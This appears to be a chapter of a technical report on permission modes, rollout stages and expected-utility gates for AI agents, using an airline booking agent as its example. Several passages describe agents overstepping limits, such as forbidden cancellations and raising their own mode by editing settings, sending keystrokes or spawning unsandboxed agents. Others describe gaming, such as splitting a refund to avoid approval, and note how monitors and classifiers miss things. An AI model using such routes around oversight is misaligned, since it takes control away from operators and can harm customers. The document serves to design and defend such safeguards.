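| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A short list of actions still leads to a prompt or a denial |

The modes differ in more than how much authority they give the agent. "Don't ask" gives the agent no more authority than Manual does with the same pre-approved actions, but it handles actions that need approval differently when nobody is there to give it, which makes it suitable for automated jobs. A rule that explicitly denies an action applies in every mode, including Bypass permissions. An operator who never wants the agent to push code to a certain repository can write that rule once instead of relying on users to choose the right mode.

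Codex has separate settings for access and approval, which a list of modes tends to merge. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox mode determines what the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask. The sandbox can be read-only, allow writes only in the workspace, or be turned off. The approval policy can require the agent to ask before any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never to ask. "Full access" turns off both the sandbox and approval requests.

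Separate settings for approval and access allow combinations that a single scale would leave out. An agent that works overnight can't usefully ask questions, but a narrow sandbox can still keep its mistakes within one folder even though nobody reviews its commands. On a single scale from "asks often and reaches little" to "never asks and reaches everything", the operator would have to grant wide access just to stop the questions.

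A third choice is who answers approval requests. Codex can send them to a second agent instead of the user, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The first agent's writable folders and network access stay the same. The reviewing agent sees only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it doesn't review harmful actions that the sandbox already permits.

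### Preview and shadow evaluation

Operators need a way to build a new agent's track record without risking real damage. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes four stages for doing this in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs language-model agents on code repositories. A workflow starts by writing reports only, then moves to "staged" operation, which previews the changes it would make. If necessary, it next goes through shadow evaluation, in which it makes real changes to a target outside production. It writes directly to the live system only in the final stage.

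A preview lets maintainers check a workflow's decisions, while shadow evaluation tests how it carries them out. Suppose a workflow reads new bug reports and closes duplicates. In a preview, maintainers see that it would close report 212 as a duplicate of report 87 and can judge whether that is correct. They can't see whether two copies of the workflow started simultaneously would both post the same comment, or whether the workflow's credentials would let it write to a second repository. Shadow evaluation exposes such faults because the workflow actually writes to a disposable repository, and maintainers inspect the resulting state.

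GitHub recommends preview when the main risk is a bad decision, and shadow evaluation when the write path needs testing. These terms can confuse machine learning readers, because a model in "shadow mode" in their field usually receives live inputs while the system ignores its outputs, which is closer to GitHub's preview.

For the booking agent, shadow evaluation would mean running it against a copy of the reservation database. The copy would show whether a cancellation also releases the seat and starts the refund, but not how customers respond. A payment service would need a test version so that no money moves. Someone would still have to compare each decision with the airline's rules, because a tool that doesn't enforce those rules can successfully cancel a reservation that the agent should have left in place.

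The operator also has to record the trial properly for it to serve as evidence. GitHub advises saving the agent's prediction when it makes the decision, since a later reconstruction from logs may not match it. When someone corrects the prediction, the operator should record who did so, whether that was a person or a program, and whether the source is trustworthy. Otherwise, if a second automated workflow closed the same bug report, it could look as if a person had confirmed the agent's prediction. The live system remains the authoritative record of what happened, and the operator deletes the shadow copy after the trial.

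Claude Code's Plan mode is a looser form of preview, because the user approves a plan rather than the exact writes. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests. Part of the difference must come from taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan, but it still suggests that people review a few substantial proposals more carefully than a stream of small ones.

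### Evidence for moving up

Operators easily promote an agent on too few runs, because a short series without errors looks better than it is. If an agent makes no serious error in *n* independent runs, the highest error rate still compatible with that record at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

After 20 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be 14 percent, and after 100 it could still be 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes 299 clean runs. If even one failure in a thousand would be disastrous, the operator needs about 3,000. Few operators can collect that many under supervision, which is a reason to keep such actions out of the unsupervised modes altogether.

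The formula assumes that the runs resemble the work the agent will do after promotion. Three hundred seat changes provide little evidence about cancellations, so each class of action needs its own count. Changing the model, prompt or tools also produces a different agent, so its count should start again from zero. The operator can shorten the second trial by replaying recorded cases through the new version in preview.

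A series of approvals is weaker evidence than a series of correct actions, because the people approving may not be reading. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. If staff caught serious errors at that rate, and 5 percent of an agent's proposals contained one, staff would reject only 0.7 percent of all its proposals for serious errors. Someone should therefore carefully audit a sample of the approved actions. The operator can also plant a few known bad proposals, as the study did, to learn how reliable the approvals are.

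Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for one subscription plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), opened it to all users in July, and made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August. It based the August decision on the same experiment, which compared auto mode with the mode it would replace. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

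Comparing a mode with its predecessor is a sensible standard, because no mode is free of errors. The comparison is limited, however, because the testers did not work on their own projects and so had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Since users chose their own modes, some of that gap may reflect differences in the work they did in each. Both results support the change for an average user, but an unusually attentive reviewer might do better than the classifier.

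### Moving down and returning

Operators can wait for evidence before promoting an agent to a higher mode, but they often can't wait before demoting it, so they should specify in advance which events lower the mode automatically. Typical triggers are a forbidden action that took effect, a series of rejections, the loss of information the gate depends on, and signs that an attacker is influencing the agent.

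Claude Code and Codex both limit rejections, but they count them differently. Claude Code's limits are 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. According to OpenAI, Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. With a session-wide total, an agent can reach the limit just because the session is long, even if its behaviour has not worsened. If 1 percent of its reviewed actions are blocked, it will reach 20 blocks after about 2,000 reviewed actions. Codex's second limit instead depends on the recent denial rate, which must reach 20 percent, and ignores older denials.

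Codex then ends the turn. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in an interactive session suspends auto mode, asks the user about the action, and resumes auto mode if the user approves. Users approve nearly all prompts, so many of these suspensions probably last for a single action. When Claude Code runs without a user and has no other way to ask, it refuses the action but lets the agent continue. An operator who runs it that way needs a separate limit on time or spending to end a fruitless loop.

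A gate can wrongly reject an agent's actions. Nearly all of the baggage gate's rejections in the airline tests were false blocks, so three in a row would usually have demoted an agent that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The system can demote the agent immediately in either case, but someone should determine whether the agent or the gate was wrong before the rejections count against the agent's record.

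Anyone responsible for the system, and the system itself, should be able to lower the mode, but only a person or program independent of the agent should be able to raise it. Pan and Hou apply this principle to levels of review. Any of several events can tighten review during a task, such as an agent on the Light path selecting a tool that writes. Only the orchestrator can relax it, and only after the cause of the added risk has been resolved, so the agent doing the work cannot certify its own task as safe.

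An agent with a command line can try to raise its own mode indirectly, and Claude Code defends against several ways of doing this. A project's settings files can't start a session in auto mode or Bypass permissions. This matters because a project may come from a stranger, and the agent can often edit its files. In auto mode, the classifier by default blocks the agent's attempts to send keystrokes to its own interface or to launch another agent without approvals or a sandbox. If a user tells the agent not to deploy until they have reviewed the code, the agent's belief that the review has happened doesn't lift the restriction. However, the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time and loses it if the system shortens the conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule where the user needs a guarantee.

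The rules for changing modes must also cover decisions already under way. If a user switches modes while Claude Code's classifier is still reviewing an action, the system discards the verdict if the action would not have gone to the classifier in the new mode. In most modes, it then asks the user. Without this rule, an action could run under a permission the user had just withdrawn.

Operators can also restore an agent's authority in steps. In a case reported in July 2026, OpenAI paused a model designed for long-running tasks and later restored it under monitoring. Monitored restoration is useful because a pause stops the harm but doesn't show whether the repair worked. To find out, operators have to let the agent act again while watching it more closely than before.

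### A margin against rapid switching

Using the same threshold for moves up and down makes an agent switch back and forth between modes. Suppose the booking agent works in Routine mode if it makes at most 5 minor errors in a batch of 100 changes, and in Propose mode otherwise. An agent with a true error rate of 5 percent would exceed the limit in 38 percent of batches by chance alone. It would change mode after almost half of all batches, and staff would often lose track of which changes needed their approval.

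The remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for moving down and returning, with a gap between them. If the same agent moves down after 9 or more errors in a batch and returns only after a batch with at most 1, it changes mode after about 5 percent of batches. These figures assume independent errors, but real errors tend to cluster, so an operator should test the thresholds on past records.

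Requiring the agent to stay in the lower mode for a fixed period has a similar effect and gives staff time to find the cause. This delay should apply only to moves to a higher mode. The gap should apply only to minor errors, because it slows the system's reaction to a gradual decline. One serious error should lower the mode immediately.

The lower mode must still produce evidence, or the agent can never qualify to leave it. In Propose mode, staff can assess each proposed change and count the errors. In Read mode the agent proposes nothing, so the operator has to run previews before promoting it.

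### A transition table for the booking agent

The table below combines these rules for the booking agent's four modes. The numbers are illustrative, and an airline would set its own based on how much an error costs.

| Move | Condition | Who authorises it | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read to Propose | Staff audit 100 previews and find no forbidden change | Service manager | None |
| Propose to Routine, first time | 300 audited seat and baggage proposals in a row without a serious error, and correct results on a copy of the booking system | Service manager and system owner | 14 days in Propose |
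| Routine to Extended | 300 audited cancellation proposals in a row without a serious error, and correct results on the copy | Service manager and system owner | 30 days in Routine |
| Extended to Routine | One forbidden cancellation takes effect | Automatic | None |
| Routine or Extended to Propose | 3 rejections in a row, or 9 or more minor errors in 100 changes | Automatic | None |
| Propose back to Routine | At most 1 minor error in the latest 100 proposals, and staff have explained any series of rejections | Service manager | 7 days in Propose |
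| Any mode to Read | The gate can't read the reservation's state, or someone suspects that an attacker controls the agent | Automatic, or any member of staff | None |

Suppose an agent in Extended mode cancels a reservation that the airline's rules protect, and a nightly audit finds the error. The gate missed it because its copy of the fare conditions was out of date. The system moves the agent to Routine, where it can still change seats and add bags. Any cancellation that the gate has approved but not yet dispatched goes to a staff member. To regain Extended mode, the agent needs 300 new cancellation proposals without a serious error and at least 30 days in Routine. The owner also has to correct the fare data, since even a careful agent would repeat the error with outdated data.

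The agent collects those proposals while it works in Routine, because it still prepares cancellations for staff to approve. At ten a day, collecting 300 proposals takes a month. An airline with ten cancellations a week would need more than six months, and might reasonably decide to keep that approval step permanently.

The demotion may come in the middle of a task. If the agent is moving a customer to a later flight and has already cancelled the old reservation, losing permission to make the new one would leave the customer without a flight. The gate can avoid this by treating the cancellation and the new booking as one operation that either succeeds or fails as a whole. If the booking system doesn't support this, the gate should immediately pass the unfinished task to a person, with a record of what the agent has done.

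The same problem is more immediate for robots, since an unnecessary restriction may freeze a robot mid-task, as *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out. A robot arm that loses permission to move while holding a heavy part over a workbench is unsafe. For each demotion, the designer therefore has to specify how the robot finishes or abandons its current movement and which new movements it may start.

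### Coarse modes and mistaken modes

If the available modes differ too much in what they permit, users tend to choose the more permissive one. A developer who finds Manual mode tiresome may turn off nearly all checks just to avoid approving routine test commands. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rule to pre-approve shell commands. It found that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed an entire interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in Bypass permissions mode.

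Broad permission rules also make a mode's name misleading. In Manual mode with blanket permission for Python, the agent must ask before running some commands, but it can achieve the same effects through a Python script without asking. Claude Code suspends these broad rules when it enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. OpenAI advises Codex users to permit specific commands, such as a project's test command, and to add particular folders to the sandbox. If many users make the same exception, the designer probably needs to add a mode or move a class of action into a lower one.

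More modes also increase the risk that the operator doesn't know which one is active. Claude Code displays the current mode in a status bar, but users can still make mistakes when switching modes, which they do by pressing a key combination repeatedly. If both optional modes are enabled, Bypass permissions comes just before auto mode, so a user who stops one press early turns off almost all checks. The same key combination normally exits Plan mode, but it approves the plan if one is awaiting approval.

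A mode's name may also cover different permissions in different sessions. In Plan mode, the classifier or the user usually checks shell commands. But if the user started an interactive terminal session with Bypass permissions available, most commands run during planning without either check, and the agent is no longer blocked from editing files before approval. A colleague who sees "plan mode on" in such a session could reasonably but wrongly assume that the agent can't yet change anything.

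Several design choices reduce these errors. A control that lets operators select a mode by name keeps them from passing through other modes on the way. Requiring confirmation only for moves to a more permissive mode prevents accidental promotion without delaying demotion. Each approval request can state the active mode and what the approval will permit, because the operator is already looking there. The gate should also record the mode with every action it dispatches. If an agent deletes a file, the record then shows whether the gate failed to enforce the mode or the operator had selected a mode that allowed the deletion.

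## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait by expected utility

An execution mode defines which classes of action an agent may take without approval. Within those limits, a utility gate determines whether the agent should take a particular action now, ask a person or wait.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the booking agent proposes a change to a reservation. Let *p* be the probability that the change is right, *B* its benefit if it is right, *H* the harm if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking a person, including the delay. *B*, *H* and *c* must use the same unit, such as dollars. The three options are then worth:

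- acting: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*
- asking a reliable reviewer: *pB* − *c*
- waiting: 0

A reliable reviewer approves the change if it is right, so the agent still gains *B*, and stops it if it is wrong, so nobody suffers *H*. Asking lowers the agent's utility by *c* in both cases, while waiting leaves everything as it is.

Acting beats asking when the expected harm, (1 − *p*)*H*, is smaller than the cost of the question. Rearranged, the condition is

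*p* > 1 − *c*/*H*.

The benefit *B* cancels when comparing acting with asking, because the agent gains it either way. It affects only the comparisons with waiting. Asking beats waiting when *p* > *c*/*B*, and acting beats waiting when *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

With *B* = 10 and *c* = 1, the agent should cancel a reservation (*H* = 200) without asking only when *p* exceeds 0.995. For a seat change (*H* = 5), the threshold is 0.8. An agent that is 90 percent sure should therefore change the seat but ask about the cancellation. In both cases, it should leave the reservation alone if *p* is below 0.1, because the proposal is too unlikely to be right to justify a reviewer's time.

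Asking a person is not worthwhile at any level of confidence when *c* exceeds *BH*/(*B* + *H*), which is about 3.3 for the seat change. If *c* is 4, the agent should change the seat when *p* is above one third and otherwise do nothing.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

If the reviewer misses a share *m* of wrong actions, asking is worth only *pB* − (1 − *p*)*mH* − *c*. Acting then beats asking when

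*p* > 1 − *c*/((1 − *m*)*H*).

If the reviewer misses half the errors, asking about the cancellation prevents less harm, so the threshold for acting alone falls from 0.995 to 0.99. The threshold for asking rather than waiting changes much more, rising from *p* = 0.1 with a reliable reviewer to 0.918. An agent that is 80 percent sure should therefore ask a reliable reviewer about the cancellation, but drop the proposal if the only reviewer available misses half the errors.

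The best direct evidence on how well people review such requests is the Anthropic experiment described earlier. In it, 13.6 percent of testers refused a clearly dangerous command, which gives *m* = 0.864. The table shows the rule's recommendation for each reviewer, again with *B* = 10 and *c* = 1.

| Harm if wrong | Errors the reviewer misses | Wait if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Act if *p* is above |
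|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 0.100 | 0.100 and 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.918 | 0.918 and 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 200 | 86.4% | 0.951 | 0.951 and 0.963 | 0.963 |
| 5 | None | 0.100 | 0.100 and 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.280 | 0.280 and 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 86.4% | 0.333 | Never | 0.333 |

Approval requests have almost no value if the reviewer is as unreliable as the testers. An employee who knows the airline's bookings may do much better than testers on an unfamiliar project.

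When the threshold for acting alone falls, it usually makes more sense to improve the review, since a lower threshold is not a reason to trust the agent more. At *p* = 0.95, asking about the cancellation is worth 3.5 if the reviewer misses half the errors and 7.5 if they miss a tenth. The airline would therefore gain from spending up to 4 more units on each review, for instance on a clear summary and enough time to read it.

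The cost of asking, *c*, also tends to leave out the attention that each question takes away from later ones. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day, one of which is a wrong cancellation. If one more request makes the reviewer half a percentage point more likely to miss that error, it adds 0.005 × 200 = 1 to the expected harm. The true cost of the question is then 2, not the 1 that the gate assumed. How quickly accuracy falls as requests increase is an open question, and it can't be worked out from Anthropic's single refusal rate. An operator who already plants known bad proposals can estimate it by comparing the results from busy and quiet days.

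### What waiting is worth

Waiting is worth zero only if nothing changes in the meantime. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help without being told to, includes the option to observe more and step in later in the value of staying silent. Suppose the drone in the rover mission will send a better position in ten seconds, which will settle whether the destination is right. Waiting is then worth *pB* − *d*, where *d* is the utility lost to the delay. If *d* is less than *c*, the gate should wait for the drone instead of asking an operator.

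Waiting can also use up energy an agent needs for its task. *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution* (Russino, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes planning software for a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa. The lander's battery can't be recharged and loses some energy even when the lander is idle. Earth is out of contact for more than 42 hours in every 84, so waiting for an answer to an unexpected question may take up a good part of the mission. The planner assigns value to collecting samples and a larger value to sending the results home, but counts neither until the data have reached Earth. This makes the planner less likely to use the last of the battery on a sample whose results the lander can't send. In simulations, a lander that revised its own plan was more consistently productive than one that followed a fixed plan.

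The same design still lets humans make some decisions. In one version of the mission, the software stops sampling at set checkpoints until operators on Earth release a "ground hold", regardless of the planner's estimate of another sample's value. Operators can switch these holds off to let the lander continue alone.

### Where the rule comes from

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed ways to combine automated services with direct control by the user. His test system was LookOut, a Microsoft program for scheduling meetings, which had to decide when to offer help to someone reading email. Lecture slides from UBC give his formula for the expected utility of acting:

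EU(act) = *p*(G|E) *u*(A, G) + [1 − *p*(G|E)] *u*(A, ¬G)

Here *p*(G|E) is the probability that the user has a certain goal, given the evidence. The other two terms are the utilities of acting when the user has that goal and when the user does not. The system calculates the same sum for not acting and chooses the option with the larger result. If correct help has utility *B*, unwanted help −*H* and inaction zero, the threshold is *H*/(*B* + *H*), as derived above. Horvitz's version is more general because it can also assign a utility to failing to help. If failing to give wanted help has utility −*w*, the threshold falls to *H*/(*B* + *H* + *w*).

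Tang and colleagues note that Horvitz's analysis also includes dialogue as an option between inaction and automated action. Horvitz's patent application from the same year describes one mode in which the program acts automatically and another in which it suggests an action and waits for approval.

Chow's reject option, from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, lets a program decline to classify an input. If an error carries a loss of *H* and a rejection a loss of *c*, the program should accept its best guess only when the probability that the guess is right is at least 1 − *c*/*H*. This is the same threshold as for asking a reliable reviewer, because a rejection also replaces an uncertain loss with a fixed one.

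Chow's rule assumes that every rejection carries the same penalty. Later research on learning to defer drops this assumption and trains a program to predict how well a particular person would handle each case. Suppose the airline's staff catch 95 percent of errors about fares but only 40 percent of errors about connecting flights. For a harm of 200, the agent should act alone when its confidence is above 0.995 on a fare question and above 0.988 on a connection. If it is too unsure to act alone, it should also be less willing to rely on staff approval for a connection than for a fare. To learn such differences, the program needs records of the reviewers' mistakes as well as its own.

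### A score for saving effort

Some recent agents use a utility score to avoid wasted work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, built a controller that chooses at each step whether a language model should answer, retrieve a document, call a tool, verify its work or stop. It gives each action *a* in the current state *s* a score:

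*U*(*a*|*s*) = Gain − λ₁ StepCost − λ₂ Uncertainty − λ₃ Redundancy

Gain is the expected value of taking the step. StepCost roughly estimates the time and computation the step uses, and Redundancy penalises steps that resemble earlier ones. Uncertainty is meant to discourage the agent from stopping before it has enough evidence. The weights λ let an operator decide how much each penalty counts, and the logged components show why the agent took another step.

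The tests used 200 questions that require facts from several documents. A simpler version of the controller used 1,294 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per question. Detecting steps with similar meanings reduced this by 10.6 percent with no loss of answer quality. ReAct, a standard loop in which the model itself chooses each step, used only 547 tokens per question and gave better answers. However, the controller did make the agent's choices easier to inspect.

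The score doesn't guarantee safety either, because it has no term for harm. A forbidden cancellation may score well because it uses few resources, is new and does much to fulfil the customer's request. The language model also estimates its own gain and uncertainty. In the experiment, the gain estimate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the quality of the final answer, and the uncertainty estimate had almost none. Liu and colleagues therefore treat these estimates as rough control signals, not probabilities.

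### A gate that weighs the consequences

A safety gate needs a loss that depends on the action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably use the address for routine printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The stored memory is the same in both cases, so a score for the memory alone can't determine when the agent should check.

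The AMV-Guard gate identifies the facts that a proposed action relies on and estimates the probability that each is wrong. It then decides whether to proceed, check a fact or decline. It allows the action only if the expected loss and the probability of harm are both within set limits and declining would not be better.

The two limits rule out different actions. Suppose the expected loss may not exceed 0.5, and the probability of a loss above 0.5 may not exceed 5 percent. An action with a 30 percent chance of losing 1 unit has an expected loss of 0.3, which is acceptable, but it exceeds the limit on probability. An action with a 1 percent chance of losing 200 units meets the limit on probability, but its expected loss of 2 is too high.

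AMV-Guard decides whether to check a fact by comparing what the agent would do after each possible answer. Wang and colleagues show that a check's value can't be measured by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the proposed action, because that expected reduction is always zero. A favourable answer lowers the estimated risk and an unfavourable one raises it, and the changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. If the agent is deciding whether to ship a parcel, for example, a check has value only if an unfavourable answer would stop a planned shipment or a favourable one would release a held one.

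Higher stakes can therefore make a check useless. Suppose the address has a 28 percent chance of being wrong and the available check gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. After a favourable answer, the chance that the address is wrong is still

0.28 × 0.1 / (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1) ≈ 0.041.

If losing a parcel is more than about 24 times as bad as declining to ship, the agent should decline even after this favorable result, so it has no reason to run the check. It needs a better check, such as a call to the recipient.

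Two checks can also be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. A cancellation might require both a valid insurance policy and a certain fare type, so confirming only one would not let the agent proceed. A gate that evaluates the value of one check at a time would run neither. When AMV-Guard evaluated checks two steps ahead, the share of safe actions it allowed rose from 17 to 100 percent in one set of development tests.

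On ToolSandbox, a benchmark that simulates messaging and other phone-like tools, running every proposed action caused harm in 67 percent of the cases that the gate could assess. With AMV-Guard, none of those cases ended in harm, and the gate allowed every safe action. It spent 34 percent less on checks than a version that did not adapt to earlier answers. These figures exclude cases in which the agent had misunderstood the user or chosen the wrong action from the start. Including them, 7 percent of runs ended in harm, because the gate tests whether the facts behind an action are true, not whether the user wanted it. The researchers transferred only the core of the method to AppWorld, a second simulated environment. There, the gate let through harmful actions in 8 percent of cases, and the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without a gate.

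### Limiting interruptions

If questions burden the user, an operator can cap them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) call this cap an interruption budget and test it on eight language models in four customer-service settings with simulated users. They count each question as one unit of burden, plus up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to another if it is avoidable, for example because the user has already given the answer. When two conversations had the same number of questions, two human annotators judged the one with the higher calculated burden more tiring in 75 percent of the answers that expressed a preference, which supports the idea that burden depends on more than the number of questions.

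| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total reward under these budgets, but that figure overstates how well they did, because they earned much of the reward without asking anything. The last column shows only the improvement from asking questions. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by 16 percent, and a gate that compared each question's estimated information with a threshold didn't reduce it at all.

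The right budget depends on how well a model asks questions. In the telecom setting without a cap, GPT-4.1, an older model, asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 reward points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Reviewing each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13 percent at the same budget, because most of the questions the agents then dropped were avoidable.

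When an agent in this study had used up its budget for asking, it went ahead without an answer. A safety gate should instead remove asking from the options and compare acting with waiting, because an exhausted budget isn't permission to act. For the cancellation with *H* = 200 and *p* = 0.9, acting has an expected utility of −11, so the agent should wait. Approvals that the operator's rules require also need to stay outside the budget, as they did in the study.

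A question budget works best if the gate saves questions for the cases where asking raises expected utility most. Suppose one question remains, and the agent is 70 percent sure about a seat change and 90 percent sure about a cancellation. Asking about the seat is worth 6 and changing it straight away is worth 5.5, so asking gains 0.5. Asking about the cancellation is worth 8 and the best alternative, waiting, is worth 0, so asking gains 8. When the budget is short, the gate can subtract more than *c* from the value of asking each question. If it subtracts 2, it changes the seat without asking and keeps its question for the cancellation.

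Zhang and colleagues measured how tiring the questions were and how well the agents performed, but not whether users answered accurately. Their results therefore support limiting unnecessary questions, but don't show that people catch more errors when they receive fewer approval requests.

### Learning from the options the agent did not take

The gate needs estimates of *p*, *B* and *H*, but ordinary logs are a poor source. If the agent asked a question and then succeeded, the log doesn't show whether it would have succeeded without asking. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) collected these missing outcomes by saving the state of a simulated task at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox and running the alternatives from each one. They made the agent take every available kind of action for one turn: ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make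 an irreversible one. After each action, the agent finished the task on its own.

This produced 3,115 outcomes, and each received the utility

*y* = *s* − λ*c* − η*r*,

where *s* is success at the task, *c* the cost of the interaction and *r* whether a critical error occurred. Here a critical error means that the environment accepted an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Both weights were 1. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the three quantities and choose the kind of action with the highest predicted utility. The resulting controller, SURE-Act, steers a larger agent whose own model does not change.

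SURE-Act achieved little of the utility gain that better choices could have produced. On held-out tasks from the 82 families used in development, a perfect selector would have gained 0.1107 in utility over always using the best single kind of action. SURE-Act gained 0.0092, or 8.3 percent of that. On 89 new families of tasks, it gained nothing. It chose to ask in only 0.36 percent of decisions. In each of 24 pairs of tasks, a missing fact was available through the tools in one version and known only to the user in the other, so the better action changed from searching to asking. SURE-Act did not choose correctly in both versions in any pair.

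The training data is part of the difficulty. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even though the agent ran at the setting that should make its output least random. One run per option is therefore weak evidence about which option is better on average.

On complete tasks from the new families, SURE-Act raised the benchmark's overall score by 0.02 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three sizes of agent. For two of those sizes, the researchers report an interval that accounts for differences between families, and both intervals include zero. Much of the improvement may also come from a stopping rule, which returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Without this rule, the controller intervened at 93 percent of decisions and lowered the score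 by 0.07 on the development tasks. A simple schedule that intervened about as often as the learned controller, always with the same kind of action, did not do detectably worse.

SURE-Act also beat adapted versions of two published decision rules by about 0.15. Those versions intervened at every decision, mostly by asking questions, so the comparison mainly shows that constant intervention hurts performance.

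The score improved even though critical errors became more frequent, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points, in all three evaluations for which the researchers report them. They describe the result as one about competence, not safety. With both weights at 1, the utility formula penalises a critical error no more than it rewards a completed task, which encourages trading safety for task completion. The study provides a good method for measuring alternatives, but its results are a reason not to let a learned utility score decide on irreversible actions.

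### Applying hard constraints first

An unauthorised irreversible action is something a gate can block outright, and giving it a price leaves open the possibility that a large enough benefit will pay for it. In the framework of Tang and colleagues, the system therefore filters the options before comparing their utility:

1. It removes every action that the operator's rules or recorded permissions do not allow. The current execution mode belongs in this step too, so a high score can't restore an action that the mode excludes.
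2. It removes every action for which the probability of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit.
3. It chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility.

Setting *H* extremely high for forbidden actions is less reliable than banning them, because the penalty is weighted by 1 − *p* and *p* is only an estimate. If a planner outputs *p* = 1, the harm term is zero however large *H* is. A ban, such as one on cancelling protected reservations, applies whatever the value of *p*. If *p* were exact, a huge penalty and a ban would nearly always lead to the same decision.

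Permission is also different from a prediction that someone would give it. An agent may be 99 percent sure that a customer would agree to a charge before the customer has agreed. Tang and colleagues keep permissions in a separate record that changes only after a verified event, such as explicit consent or its withdrawal. A customer's acceptance of earlier suggestions doesn't count. If permission is missing, the agent may still be able to ask for it, provided that it asks someone with the authority to grant it. A customer can approve a charge to their own card but can't waive the airline's cancellation policy.

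Fixed rules are sometimes wrong, as the airline's baggage gate was in nearly all its rejections. A utility gate could in principle allow an action when breaking the rule does more good than harm, but it can't distinguish such a case from one in which the agent has misread the situation. Exceptions should therefore come from a person with the authority to change the rule. Some good actions will be lost while that person decides, which is a reason to keep hard constraints few and precise.

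Filtering can also leave no good option. Waiting is usually available, but a robot arm holding a heavy part can't safely do nothing, and some rules require the agent to hand over to a person. The designer has to prepare a fallback for such cases, because comparing utilities only ranks the actions already available.

### How a utility gate goes wrong

**Overconfidence.** At high stakes, small errors in *p* can change the decision. Suppose the agent estimates *p* at 99.6 percent for the cancellation but is right only 95 percent of the time. The gate allows the cancellation, which is worth −0.5 on average, although asking a reliable reviewer would have been worth 8.5.

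Language models' stated confidence is a poor basis for such fine distinctions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of agents using four models with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the baseline. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

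In the tests of AMV-Guard, correcting the estimates against past results reduced the average gap between estimated and observed error rates from 32 to 8 percentage points. That may not be enough, because the cancellation rule depends on a margin of half a point. An operator would need about 600 error-free, independent cancellations to show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is above 0.995. Until that record exists, the cautious choice is to ask before every cancellation, whatever the estimate.

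**Harms missing from *H*.** The gate can weigh only the consequences its designer included. For a seat change, *H* = 5 may cover the inconvenience of changing back. If the change separates a small child from a parent, the harm might be 50, which raises the threshold for acting alone from 0.8 to 0.98. An agent that is 90 percent sure but still uses *H* = 5 will act when it should ask. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated environments leave out damage to reputation, delayed effects and harm to people downstream. As one precaution, the designer can set *H* from the worst plausible outcome of each class of action instead of a typical one, and have the agent ask whenever it can't tell which outcome applies.

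The scoring program can also distort utility. *Agents' Last Doubt* tested its method on airline and retail tasks but stopped each run after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark scored every unfinished run as zero. Handing the task to a person was the only action that ended a run properly, so only that action could score above zero, and the controller chose it in all 6,771 decisions. The paper identifies the fault and draws no conclusion about the controller. A less extreme error of the same kind could be mistaken for sensible caution.

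Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions a day, the chance of at least one serious harm that day is 63 percent. To keep the daily chance near 1 percent, the limit per action would have to be about 0.001 percent. A planner can also turn one large risk into several small ones, for example by splitting a refund that needs approval into ten that don't. The gate should therefore keep running totals for each customer, task and day, and apply its limits to those as well.

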